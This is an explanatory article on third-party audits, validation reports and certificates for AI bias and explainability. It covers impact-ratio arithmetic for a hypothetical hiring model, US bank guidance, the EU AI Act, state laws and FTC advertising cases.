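# Third-party certification of AI models: what audit and validation reports on bias and explainability can establish

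## What an audit report, a validation report and a certificate are

In third-party certification of AI, an outside organisation checks an AI model, or the company behind it, against written requirements and records the result in a signed document. Employers, banks and hospitals use such models to make or prepare decisions about people, and regulators and buyers often ask about bias and explainability. Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups such as women and men. Explainability is the possibility of giving the reasons for a model's output. The documents that deal with these properties have several names, which are not interchangeable. A developer can write some of these documents alone, and some cover only the company, without any examination of the model.

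A hypothetical employer buys a model to screen job applications. One thousand men and one thousand women apply, and the sex of every applicant is known. The model passes 500 of the men and 400 of the women on to a recruiter. The questions are whether the model is biased, whether anyone can explain its decisions, and whose answers the employer should trust.

### The documents and who signs them

The general name for this work is conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements. The main reference is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard. Many of its definitions depend on who does the checking. A first party provides the thing being assessed, as the model's developer does here. A second party has an interest in using it, as the employer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the thing assessed.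 A hired consultant is not necessarily a third party, because the standard treats work by an outside body that the provider controls as first-party work.

Sources classify assessors differently. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards institute, treats government separately because of its role in regulation, whereas ISO/IEC list some regulators as examples of second parties. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls an assessment third-party when the assessors are external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department might qualify. It is safer for a buyer to use a stricter definition, under which a third party is an assessor that is neither the developer nor the buyer.

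An audit is a systematic check of a model, system or organisation against stated criteria. ISO/IEC require the criteria to exist before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to collect. This also stops anyone from fitting the criteria to the findings. Beyond that requirement, writers on AI disagree about what "audit" means. Kim and colleagues use it only for a check on what a system produces, and use "assurance" for one that also covers how people built the system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests "assurance" or "evaluation" for the weaker case of a product team checking its own work. A reader can therefore learn more from a report's criteria and the auditor's name than from its title.

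The auditor records the result in an audit report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, calls for the report to include the scope, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which they hold, recommendations, and the assurance level, or how much confidence the auditor intends the opinion to give.

A validation report sets out the tests someone ran on a model, the results, and whether the model suits a stated use. ISO and IEC distinguish validation, which concerns whether a claim about an intended use is plausible, from verification, which concerns whether a claim about past events or results is true. For example, verification would check the claim that a model passed 400 of 1,000 women in March, while validation would assess the claim that it is suitable for screening warehouse applicants. The March figures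 support the second claim only if future applicants and jobs resemble those in March.

An attestation is a signed statement that something is so. It is called a declaration when the developer signs it and certification when a third party does. A certificate is a certification body's formal statement that a model, system or organisation met stated requirements at a given time. European product rules use both forms of attestation. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that under the CE mark, manufacturers may declare that their own products comply, but for high-risk products an accredited outside assessor must review the design, run tests and report. The standards bodies ISO and IEC note in their definition that neither form is, by itself, a legal guarantee. ISO does not certify anyone, so "ISO certified" always means that another organisation issued the certificate.

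Accreditation means that an authoritative body has recognized a certifier or auditor as competent and impartial. The accreditor need not have examined the screening model.

| Document | Who signs it | What it might contain in the screening case |
|---|---|---|
| Validation report | The developer or an outside tester | Results for version 3 of the model on 2,000 applications, and a judgement on whether it suits warehouse hiring |
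| Audit report | An auditor, who may or may not be a third party | Findings on version 3 against criteria fixed in advance, with reasons |
| Declaration | The developer | "Version 3 meets requirement X" |
| Certificate | A certification body, as a third party | "Version 3 met requirement X on 1 March" |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | "This certification body is competent to assess against requirement X" |

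### What a certificate can be about

"Requirement X" may concern how the developer works, as in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. The certifier then examines how a company assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses risks and corrects faults. Most people know this kind of certificate best. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from a former international association of accreditation bodies, describes certification as usually associated with quality and environmental management. Such a certificate is evidence about the developer's process. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes it from an engagement that examines how a particular system behaves. In the screening case, the developer could run an orderly company and still sell a model that passes far fewer women than men.

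A certificate can instead cover what a model does in tests. This is closer to the employer's worry but narrower, since the tests cover only certain applications, on certain dates, for one version of the model. The researcher Jakob Mökander calls checks on companies "process audits" and checks on models "technology-oriented audits", and finds little dialogue between the people who study them. Kim and colleagues combine the two because they think each gives an incomplete signal. They acknowledge that they assume a link between good process and good behaviour and have not shown one.

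The last possibility is a statement that the model, or the employer's use of it, complies with a law. This requires a legal judgement as well as measurements, because someone must decide what the statute requires, whether it covers this employer and which defences apply. The law can also change without any change in the model or its measurements. In June 2026, for example, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded that the federal guidelines on employee selection adopt an unconstitutional reading of the main employment discrimination statute.

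### Measuring a difference between groups

Those guidelines are the home of the best-known rule of thumb for bias in hiring, and the rule rests on simple arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. For the men it is 500/1,000, or 0.5, and for the women 400/1,000, or 0.4. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

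impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure that looks neutral works against a group in practice. The screening model's ratio is exactly 0.8, so the rule does not flag it. If the model had selected 399 women instead of 400, the ratio would be 0.798 and the rule would flag it, though hardly anyone would say that a difference of one applicant in 2,000 makes a fair model unfair.

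The demographic parity gap is the difference between the same two rates: 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. A gap of zero means that both groups pass at the same rate. If a choosier employer passes only 50 of 1,000 men and 40 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the gap falls to 0.01. A seller can then present the second employer's model as ten times fairer than the first by quoting only the gap, or as equally fair by quoting only the ratio. Anyone who has the selection rates can work out both measures, so the rates are the figures to ask for. Neither measure accounts for whether the applicants could do the job.

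### Explaining a single decision

Explainability usually concerns individual cases. For example, the model might score each application against a pass mark of 60, and one applicant might score 56 and fail. Two kinds of explanation of this result are common.

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for its influence on the output. In one common form, these numbers add up to the difference between the output and the average output. If the average application scores 62, short work experience might subtract 8 points from this applicant's score, a relevant diploma might add 5, and a gap in employment might subtract 3, giving 62 − 8 + 5 − 3 = 56. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. For example, with two more years of experience, the applicant would have scored 60 and passed.

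The counterfactual is more useful to the applicant because it shows what would have helped. An auditor looking for bias may learn more from the attribution, because the three points lost for a gap in employment deserve a closer look if women in the applicant pool have more such gaps than men. Either kind of explanation can be clear and sensible but still wrong. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually drove the model's output. If the model had really marked the applicant down for a postcode, the explanation about two more years of experience would sound just as plausible, and the applicant might spend two years acting on it.

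### Model, system and access

Offices seldom use a model on its own. The model is the trained program that turns an application into a score or a decision. The system is the model together with everything around it, such as the software that extracts text from CVs, any further filters, and the screen on which the recruiter sees the results. EU law makes a similar distinction for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) explain in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that such a model becomes part of a general-purpose AI system once another company builds it into a product.

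Testing the full system can give a different answer about bias than testing the model alone. Suppose the employer adds a filter after the model that discards anyone with more than a year out of work, removing 10 of the 500 men and 50 of the 400 women. The system now passes 490 men and 350 women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.35/0.49, or about 0.71. The developer's test results for the model remain correct but no longer describe what happens to applicants. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI were aimed at the model and only 3 per cent at the full system.

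How much an auditor can find out also depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and look at outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, such as its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its behaviour. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper adds its own category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, deployment details and the developer's test results.

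An auditor needs only black-box access to count who passes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. The results show how the system behaves only on the inputs the auditor tried and in the version the auditor reached, so the paper's claim that they are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice is too strong as a general statement. Casper and colleagues point out that the choice of inputs affects the result, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. They also consider explanations produced from black-box access alone often unreliable, which matters for any report that promises faithful explanations.

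The term "white-box" in a report needs checking, because sources differ on whether such access includes training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically excludes it. An auditor needs that data to find out whether the screening model learned from ten years of lopsided hiring.

### The chain of trust

An employer who receives a certificate has usually seen none of the work behind it, and relies on a chain from the accreditor to the auditor, the evidence, the report and then the model in use.

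Eclipse Dataspace CAP, an open-source project on conformity assessment, describes a hierarchy in which the owner of a certification scheme gives an accreditation body its authority, and that body accredits the organisations that do the assessing. ISO/IEC do not require this authority to come from the state and also allow it to rest on contracts or market acceptance. "Accredited" therefore means little unless the reader knows who gave the accreditation and what it covers. Accreditation to assess management systems, for example, does not show that an auditor can test models for bias.

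The auditor depends on evidence, much of which the developer may supply. If the developer supplies records from head office but omits a branch where the model passed few women, a competent auditor can correctly calculate a ratio from incomplete data. Even with complete records, assessment is difficult. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US digital rights organisation CDT, calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

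An auditor may write that version 3 of a model had an impact ratio of 0.8 on 2,000 applications, and this may appear in a sales brochure as "independently certified as unbiased". Financial auditors have long known a similar problem as the expectations gap, the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor has undertaken to check.

The last link is between the report and the model that will handle future applications. Developers retrain models, and employers change filters and pass marks. If version 4 is now in use, even an accurate report on version 3 by an accredited auditor contains no test of the current model.

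## Who asks for evidence, and what each demand covers

An employer can ask a developer for evidence in the purchase contract, and the developer can agree, refuse or offer only marketing material. Laws and regulators leave developers less choice, but their requirements vary widely. US bank supervisors have long expected a validation report on a bank's models. The EU will require a signed declaration for software that screens job applicants. Newer state laws cover the most capable AI models, and Illinois will require an annual audit of the companies that build them. Only some of these demands cover bias or explainability, and fewer still involve anyone from outside the company.

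### Bank supervisors and the validation report

Banks relied on models to approve loans and price risks long before the present interest in AI, and US supervisors set out early how to check them. From 2011 to 2026, the main text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In the guidance, validation means checking that a model performs as expected for its intended business use. This includes some of what ISO and IEC call verification, since part of the work concerns past results. The supervisors divided validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

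To evaluate conceptual soundness, a reviewer examines how the developer built the model and why. For the screening model, the reviewer would ask why it uses gaps in employment, whether the past applications it learned from resemble the employer's, and how far a score moves when one input changes slightly. Ongoing monitoring begins once the model is in use. Staff check that incoming data is accurate and that nobody changes the code without authority. They also track how often users override the output. If recruiters keep advancing applicants the model rejected, the model probably needs revision. Staff also benchmark the model by comparing it with an alternative one.

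Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. In back-testing, a common form of this analysis, the reviewer makes the comparison over a period that was not used to develop the model. Employers and banks can do outcomes analysis only in part, because nobody learns how rejected job applicants would have performed or whether people refused a loan would have repaid it.

Under the 2011 guidance, the validation report should state the model's purpose, what the reviewers examined and found, the major limitations and key assumptions, and whether the model needs adjustment or other controls. Its main readers are the bank's own managers, who have to decide whether to keep using the model.

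None of this requires a third party. The supervisors wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. Reviewers should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result, but they can be bank employees. If the bank hires outsiders, one of its employees must be able to understand and evaluate their work.

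The part of the guidance most useful to an employer covers bought-in models. It told banks to require vendors to provide evidence of how they developed the model, test results, and a clear account of the model's limitations and where its use might cause problems. Banks also had to validate their own use of the product, because the results of a vendor's tests on other customers' data might not hold for theirs. If the vendor kept its code secret, the supervisors advised banks to rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output), both of which are possible with black-box access.

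The 2011 guidance does not require comparing groups of people, and it uses the word "bias" only in connection with the reviewers' own objectivity. A model can therefore do well in outcomes analysis and still treat women and men differently. Suppose the employer hires 100 men and 100 women, and the screening model predicts that 80 of the men and 60 of the women will still be in the job after a year. If 70 of each stay, the forecast total of 140 is right, and a reviewer who looks only at the total will find no fault. But the model overestimated the number of men who would stay by ten and underestimated the number of women by ten.

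On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three elements but is a much weaker demand because it sets no enforceable standards. Ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism" on its own, although supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence.

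Several changes affect how much a reader can rely on a validation report. The 2011 text called for a review of each model at least once a year, but under the new text the timing depends on the model and its use. The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises it, so a reader can assume less about who did the checking. They also narrowed the definition of model risk from "adverse consequences" to "adverse financial consequences". If a bank wrongly refuses a woman a loan because of a model, the harm to her falls outside this definition unless the bank also loses money.

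The new guidance covers explainability only briefly. When it is impractical to evaluate the theory behind a model, reviewers can use interpretability measures (methods for finding out how a model reaches its results) or benchmarking. The guidance does not address whether an explanation is faithful or whether a customer could understand it. The fair-lending statutes govern discrimination in lending regardless of what the guidance contains.

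The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues. The Federal Reserve has superseded SR 11-7, the letter number by which many people know the 2011 guidance, but sellers of validation services may take time to stop citing it. A report that promises validation "to SR 11-7" can still describe careful work, but the text it cites is no longer current supervisory guidance.

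In November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI. It covers credit decisions among other uses and, following a presidential order, uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. An examiner may consider how well a bank can explain a system's outcomes and whether the system's data is representative. But banks have no new duty to produce a test of either, because the framework establishes no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for them, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

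### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the employer's questions much more directly. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, credit scoring, exam marking and decisions on public benefits. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk label if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. The screening model evaluates applicants using their personal data, so it would almost certainly count as high-risk.

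Under the AI Act, the main duties fall on the provider, which is usually the developer. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and attach the CE mark. Many other high-risk products with this mark need an outside assessor, but providers assess most of the AI systems on the Act's Annex III list themselves.

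The AI Act calls this self-assessment internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No outside body takes part. This is the only route the Act provides for the screening model, so only the developer signs the resulting attestation. A third party's certificate for such a model may rest on useful work, but the Act neither requires nor provides for it.

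Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance or infer their emotions, need an outside assessment unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU recognises for this purpose, or common specifications issued by the European Commission. A provider that has done so may choose internal control instead. A notified body, an assessor that an EU country has designated for the task, carries out the outside assessment. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body too.

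A notified body can see far more than a buyer can. It reviews the provider's quality system and technical documentation, and it can examine the training and test data. If the evidence does not satisfy it, it can demand more tests or run its own. The Act allows it access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have failed. Certificates can last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in products, and they can be renewed after reassessment.

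Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The technical documentation must describe the measures used to test for potentially discriminatory impacts and include dated test reports signed by the people responsible.

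The Act requires providers to test and record, but it sets no threshold separating a fair system from an unfair one. The provider of the screening model could report selection rates of 0.5 and 0.4, explain why it considers the difference acceptable, and sign the declaration. An authority might later disagree. Until then, the declaration shows that the provider has accepted responsibility for its own judgement.

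Another obstacle is that some tests need sensitive data. Comparing results by ethnicity, for example, requires knowing or estimating the applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments widened this permission, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The restriction does not affect the comparison between the 1,000 men and the 1,000 women, because EU law does not treat sex as a special category of data.

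The Act deals with explainability mainly through Article 13, which requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include, where applicable, information on how the system can help to explain its output and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. Because of these qualifiers, a provider could supply general advice on reading scores without proving that an explanation of one applicant's score is faithful. Affected people have a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions, which the organisation using the system must provide.

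The employer gets the instructions, but the Act gives it no general right to the technical documentation or the signed test reports. Public authorities can obtain those on request. Market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can also examine the data sets and, under strict conditions, the source code. An employer that wants to read the bias tests should therefore ask for them in the contract.

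Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must make their own assessment of a high-risk system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and report the results to the market surveillance authority. An ordinary private employer that uses an AI hiring tool does not have this duty.

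None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the screening model, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists an earlier date, 2 December 2026, for new prohibitions and a rule on AI-generated content, neither of which requires a bias test of a hiring tool.

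The high-risk duties also generally won't cover systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply, unless a system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. An employer in 2029 could therefore be using an older screening system that never went through a conformity assessment, so it is worth asking when the developer first put the system on the market.

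### Colorado and other US states

Colorado nearly imposed a general duty to look for bias. Its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. An employer using such a system would have had to assess its impact every year, including any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the developer would have had to tell the employer how it had evaluated the system for that risk. The legislature first postponed these duties to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before they took effect, it replaced the law with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

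The replacement law does not impose a general duty of care against algorithmic discrimination or require annual impact assessments. Developers must give users documentation, including the system's intended uses and known limitations. Users must tell people when an automated tool plays a material part in a decision about them, such as one about a job or a loan. If the decision is unfavourable, they must explain it and the tool's role in plain language. The state's attorney general enforces these rules. An employer in Colorado will therefore have to explain a rejection but will not have to test the tool for bias beforehand, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to the result.

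A 2021 Colorado law, SB 21-169, forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. Under the rules that implement it, covered insurers must document how they test for unfair discrimination and report to the state's insurance regulator. The regulator checks these reports, and insurers do not need to commission a third-party audit.

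California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, give employers an indirect reason to test hiring tools. They do not require testing, but if an applicant brings a discrimination claim, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to the case. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years. If a test showed selection rates of 0.5 and 0.4 for two groups and the employer did nothing, the test report might help the applicant's case.

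New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of hiring tools each year. The federal government's procurement memo on "unbiased" AI covers the neutrality of language models that agencies buy, not differences in selection rates.

### Audits of frontier developers

The audits that have attracted the most political attention in 2026 concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them if they don't follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators contributed to the risk assessment, among other things, but they don't have to hire any.

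The law's definition of catastrophic risk limits what evidence under the law can cover. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. The definition doesn't include the harm done by a model that unfairly rejects women who apply for jobs at thousands of employers, even though that harm would be great.

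Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Developers must report within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither law requires an annual independent audit.

Illinois requires independent audits under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers must have an independent auditor examine them every year and must publish a summary. The audit mainly checks whether the developer complies with its own safety framework. This third-party check, which the Californian law lacks, makes it harder for developers to ignore the promises they publish.

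The weakness is that the developer writes the promises. Suppose one company promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and skips the test once. Another promises only to "consider" such tests, and records that it did. The first company might fail its audit while the second passes, even if the first runs far more tests. Readers of the summary also need the framework, because it contains the criteria.

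Such an audit would cover bias only if the developer had put a relevant commitment into the framework, and the laws give it little reason to do so. Under a separate Illinois rule, in effect since January 2026, employers may not use AI in employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. An SB 315 summary about the underlying model's developer will be of little help to an employer worried about this rule.

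At the federal level, the main commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Under the central promises quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies would adopt "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports. The remaining step is internal monitoring, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

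The external auditor would therefore examine controls, and the findings would depend on which risks the company had chosen to control. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) includes protection against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems in its summary of the accord. An auditor could find that this protection works perfectly without comparing how a model treats two groups of job applicants. The accord's auditors also report to a committee of the company's board, so a buyer may not see the results.

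Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Its text reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act has a part on independent verification. Like the state laws, this part mainly concerns catastrophic risk and a developer's compliance with its own safety framework. Because the bill is only a draft, no developer has to supply anything under it.

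Sellers can still cite these audits in their marketing. Suppose the screening system runs on a frontier model whose developer has passed its annual audit in Illinois. The seller could truthfully write that the product is "built on an independently audited model". But the auditor would have examined how the developer handles catastrophic risk, not the seller's instructions to the model, the pass mark of 60 or the 600 women who failed. The employer would still need a separate test of the screening system.

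### The demands compared

The dates and duties below are those in force or planned as of December 2026. "Developer" means the company that built the model or system, and "user" means the organisation that applies it to people.

| Demand | Who supplies what, and to whom | Who checks | Bias | Explainability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance of April 2026 | The bank prepares validation results for its managers | Internal or outside reviewers; supervisors may look at the work | No comparison of groups | Interpretability measures are an option | Current, but not enforceable |
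| OCC framework for generative and agentic AI | The bank shows examiners how it manages the system | OCC examiners | Representative data is a consideration | A consideration | Current, with no new requirements |
| EU AI Act, hiring and most other Annex III uses | The developer signs a declaration, gives instructions to users and keeps test reports for authorities | The developer; authorities can check later | Yes, without a numerical limit | Yes, enough for users to interpret the output | From 2 December 2027 |
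| EU AI Act, biometric systems that do not fully apply the recognised standards or specifications | The same, plus evidence for a notified body | Notified body | Yes, without a numerical limit | Yes, as above | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products | The developer or manufacturer supplies evidence under the product's own procedure | Often a notified body | Yes, without a numerical limit | Yes, as above | From 2 August 2028 |
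| Colorado SB 26-189 | The developer documents the system for users; users give notices and reasons to the people affected | Attorney general | No general duty to test | Yes, after an unfavourable decision | From 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 21-169 | Insurers report on their testing to the state | Insurance regulator | Yes | Not the main subject | Current |
| California employment regulations | Employers keep records and can produce tests in a dispute | Courts and the state civil rights agency | Indirectly, as evidence | No specific duty | Current |
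| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers publish frameworks and report incidents to the state | State authorities; no annual audit | Outside the main subject | Outside the main subject | California current; New York from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers give evidence to an auditor and publish a summary | Independent auditor, every year | Outside the main subject | Outside the main subject | Audits from 2028 |
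| White House accord | Companies give evidence to an auditor, who reports to a board committee | External auditor | Only if the company's controls cover it | Only if the company's controls cover it | Voluntary |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Frontier developers would give evidence to an independent verifier | Independent verifier | Outside the main subject | Outside the main subject | Draft only |

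## Turning "unbiased" and "explainable" into claims that can be tested

Because the EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit for bias, developers and auditors have to decide what a claim about bias means before they can test it. Otherwise, they may sign a statement that no test could confirm.

From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision, a Californian company that made face recognition software for home security systems, advertised "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, announced a case against the company. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, alleges that the company had no tests to support the claim of zero bias. NIST had tested IntelliVision's algorithms several times between 2019 and 2023 and published error rates that differed by sex and by region of birth.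 IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC put the number at about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of their pictures. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

Deciding what evidence would have been enough is harder. Ferguson, one of the five commissioners, supported the charge in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) but declined to choose a definition of "bias". He wrote that equal error rates are one possible definition, while others depend on whether the developers meant to discriminate, how carefully they trained the system, or whether a difference between groups reflects the reality the system is supposed to measure. In his view, a company that uses the word without defining it needs evidence for every reasonable interpretation.

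The developer of the screening model could hardly meet that burden. "Unbiased" might mean that women and men pass at the same rate, that suitable women pass as often as suitable men, or that the model never receives the applicant's sex. The first claim is false, since 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women passed. The last may be true, although a penalty for gaps in employment could still put women at a disadvantage. Unless qualified, the word also covers age, ethnicity and disability, every employer and every future version of the model. An auditor who has compared 1,000 men with 1,000 women has no basis for signing a claim that broad, but can sign a narrower one.

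### The parts of a testable claim

A narrower claim needs eight parts. Here they are for the screening model, with the reason for each.

| Part | In the screening claim | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3, with a pass mark of 60 | A new version or pass mark can change who passes |
| Use | Choosing which applicants go on to a recruiter | An employer might also use the scores to set pay, which nobody has tested |
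| Population | Applicants for warehouse jobs at this employer | Applicants for office jobs may have different histories |
| Groups | Women and men, as recorded on the application form | A comparison by sex gives no information about age or ethnicity |
| Measure | Impact ratio | Otherwise the seller can pick the most flattering measure afterwards |
| Threshold | At least 0.8 | Without a limit, any result can count as acceptable |
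| Period | 1 to 31 March 2026 | Applicants and jobs change |
| Statistical confidence | A full count for March; 95 per cent for similar applicants | A result from one batch of applicants may owe something to chance |

The developer could then write: "From 1 to 31 March 2026, version 3 of the model, with a pass mark of 60, sent women who applied for warehouse jobs at this employer on to a recruiter at no less than 0.8 times the rate for men." The auditor counts the applicants and finds that the model sent on 400 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.8, which confirms the claim. This requires no statistical inference, because the claim covers only people the auditor has counted.

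Buyers usually want to know about future applicants, so the developer may want to add: "The ratio is also at least 0.8, with 95 per cent confidence, for applicants similar to those in March." This means that the auditor's method would wrongly support the claim at most five times in a hundred if the true ratio were below 0.8. The 2,000 March applications prove the first claim but not this one, because the measured ratio is exactly 0.8 and, given sampling error, the true ratio could easily be a little lower.

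Like any audit criteria, all eight parts should be fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a developer who knows the ratio is 0.76 can set the threshold at 0.75.

"Explainable" also has to be defined before it can be tested. It might mean that every rejected applicant receives a reason, that the reason accurately reflects how the model produced the score, or that a recruiter can understand it. A claim about counterfactual explanations could read: "For at least 95 per cent of the 1,100 applicants whom version 3 rejected from 1 to 31 March 2026, the application passes if the change named in the explanation is made and the model is run again." If an explanation says that two more years of experience would have been enough, the auditor adds two years to the application and checks whether the score reaches 60. The auditor can check all 1,100 applications this way, so there is again no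 sampling error to allow for.

The developer should also report the result separately for women and men. An overall rate of 95 per cent allows 55 wrong explanations, and if all 55 went to women, only about 91 per cent of the 600 rejected women would have received a correct one. Even a perfect result would leave other questions open, such as whether applicants understand the explanations, and each of those needs its own claim and test.

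### A precise number from the wrong test

A figure can look precise and still lack some of these parts. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3 per cent accurate, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had developed the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, training it on abstracts of research articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3 per cent came from the students' own tests on academic text.

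The students had also published test results for non-academic text. The model's best accuracy there was 74.5 per cent, and it recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written texts. Workado had run no tests of its own on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted. It also advertised the tool for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the model was trained only on ChatGPT's writing.

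Workado's claim had a number and a measure, but the tests behind it covered the wrong population. Using outside testers with no stake in Workado's sales did not fix that. A buyer of the screening model would face the same problem if a competent third party had tested it on applicants for office jobs and the seller quoted the result for warehouse jobs.

The case also shows how easily people confuse measures. When the FTC announced it in April 2025, the agency said the model's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose text was 53 per cent. In the complaint, that figure is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that a model classifies correctly. If both published figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model would have recognised about 96 per cent of the human ones, because the average of 96 and 53 is about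 74.5. A student worried about a false accusation and a teacher worried about missed cheating would draw different conclusions from those results.

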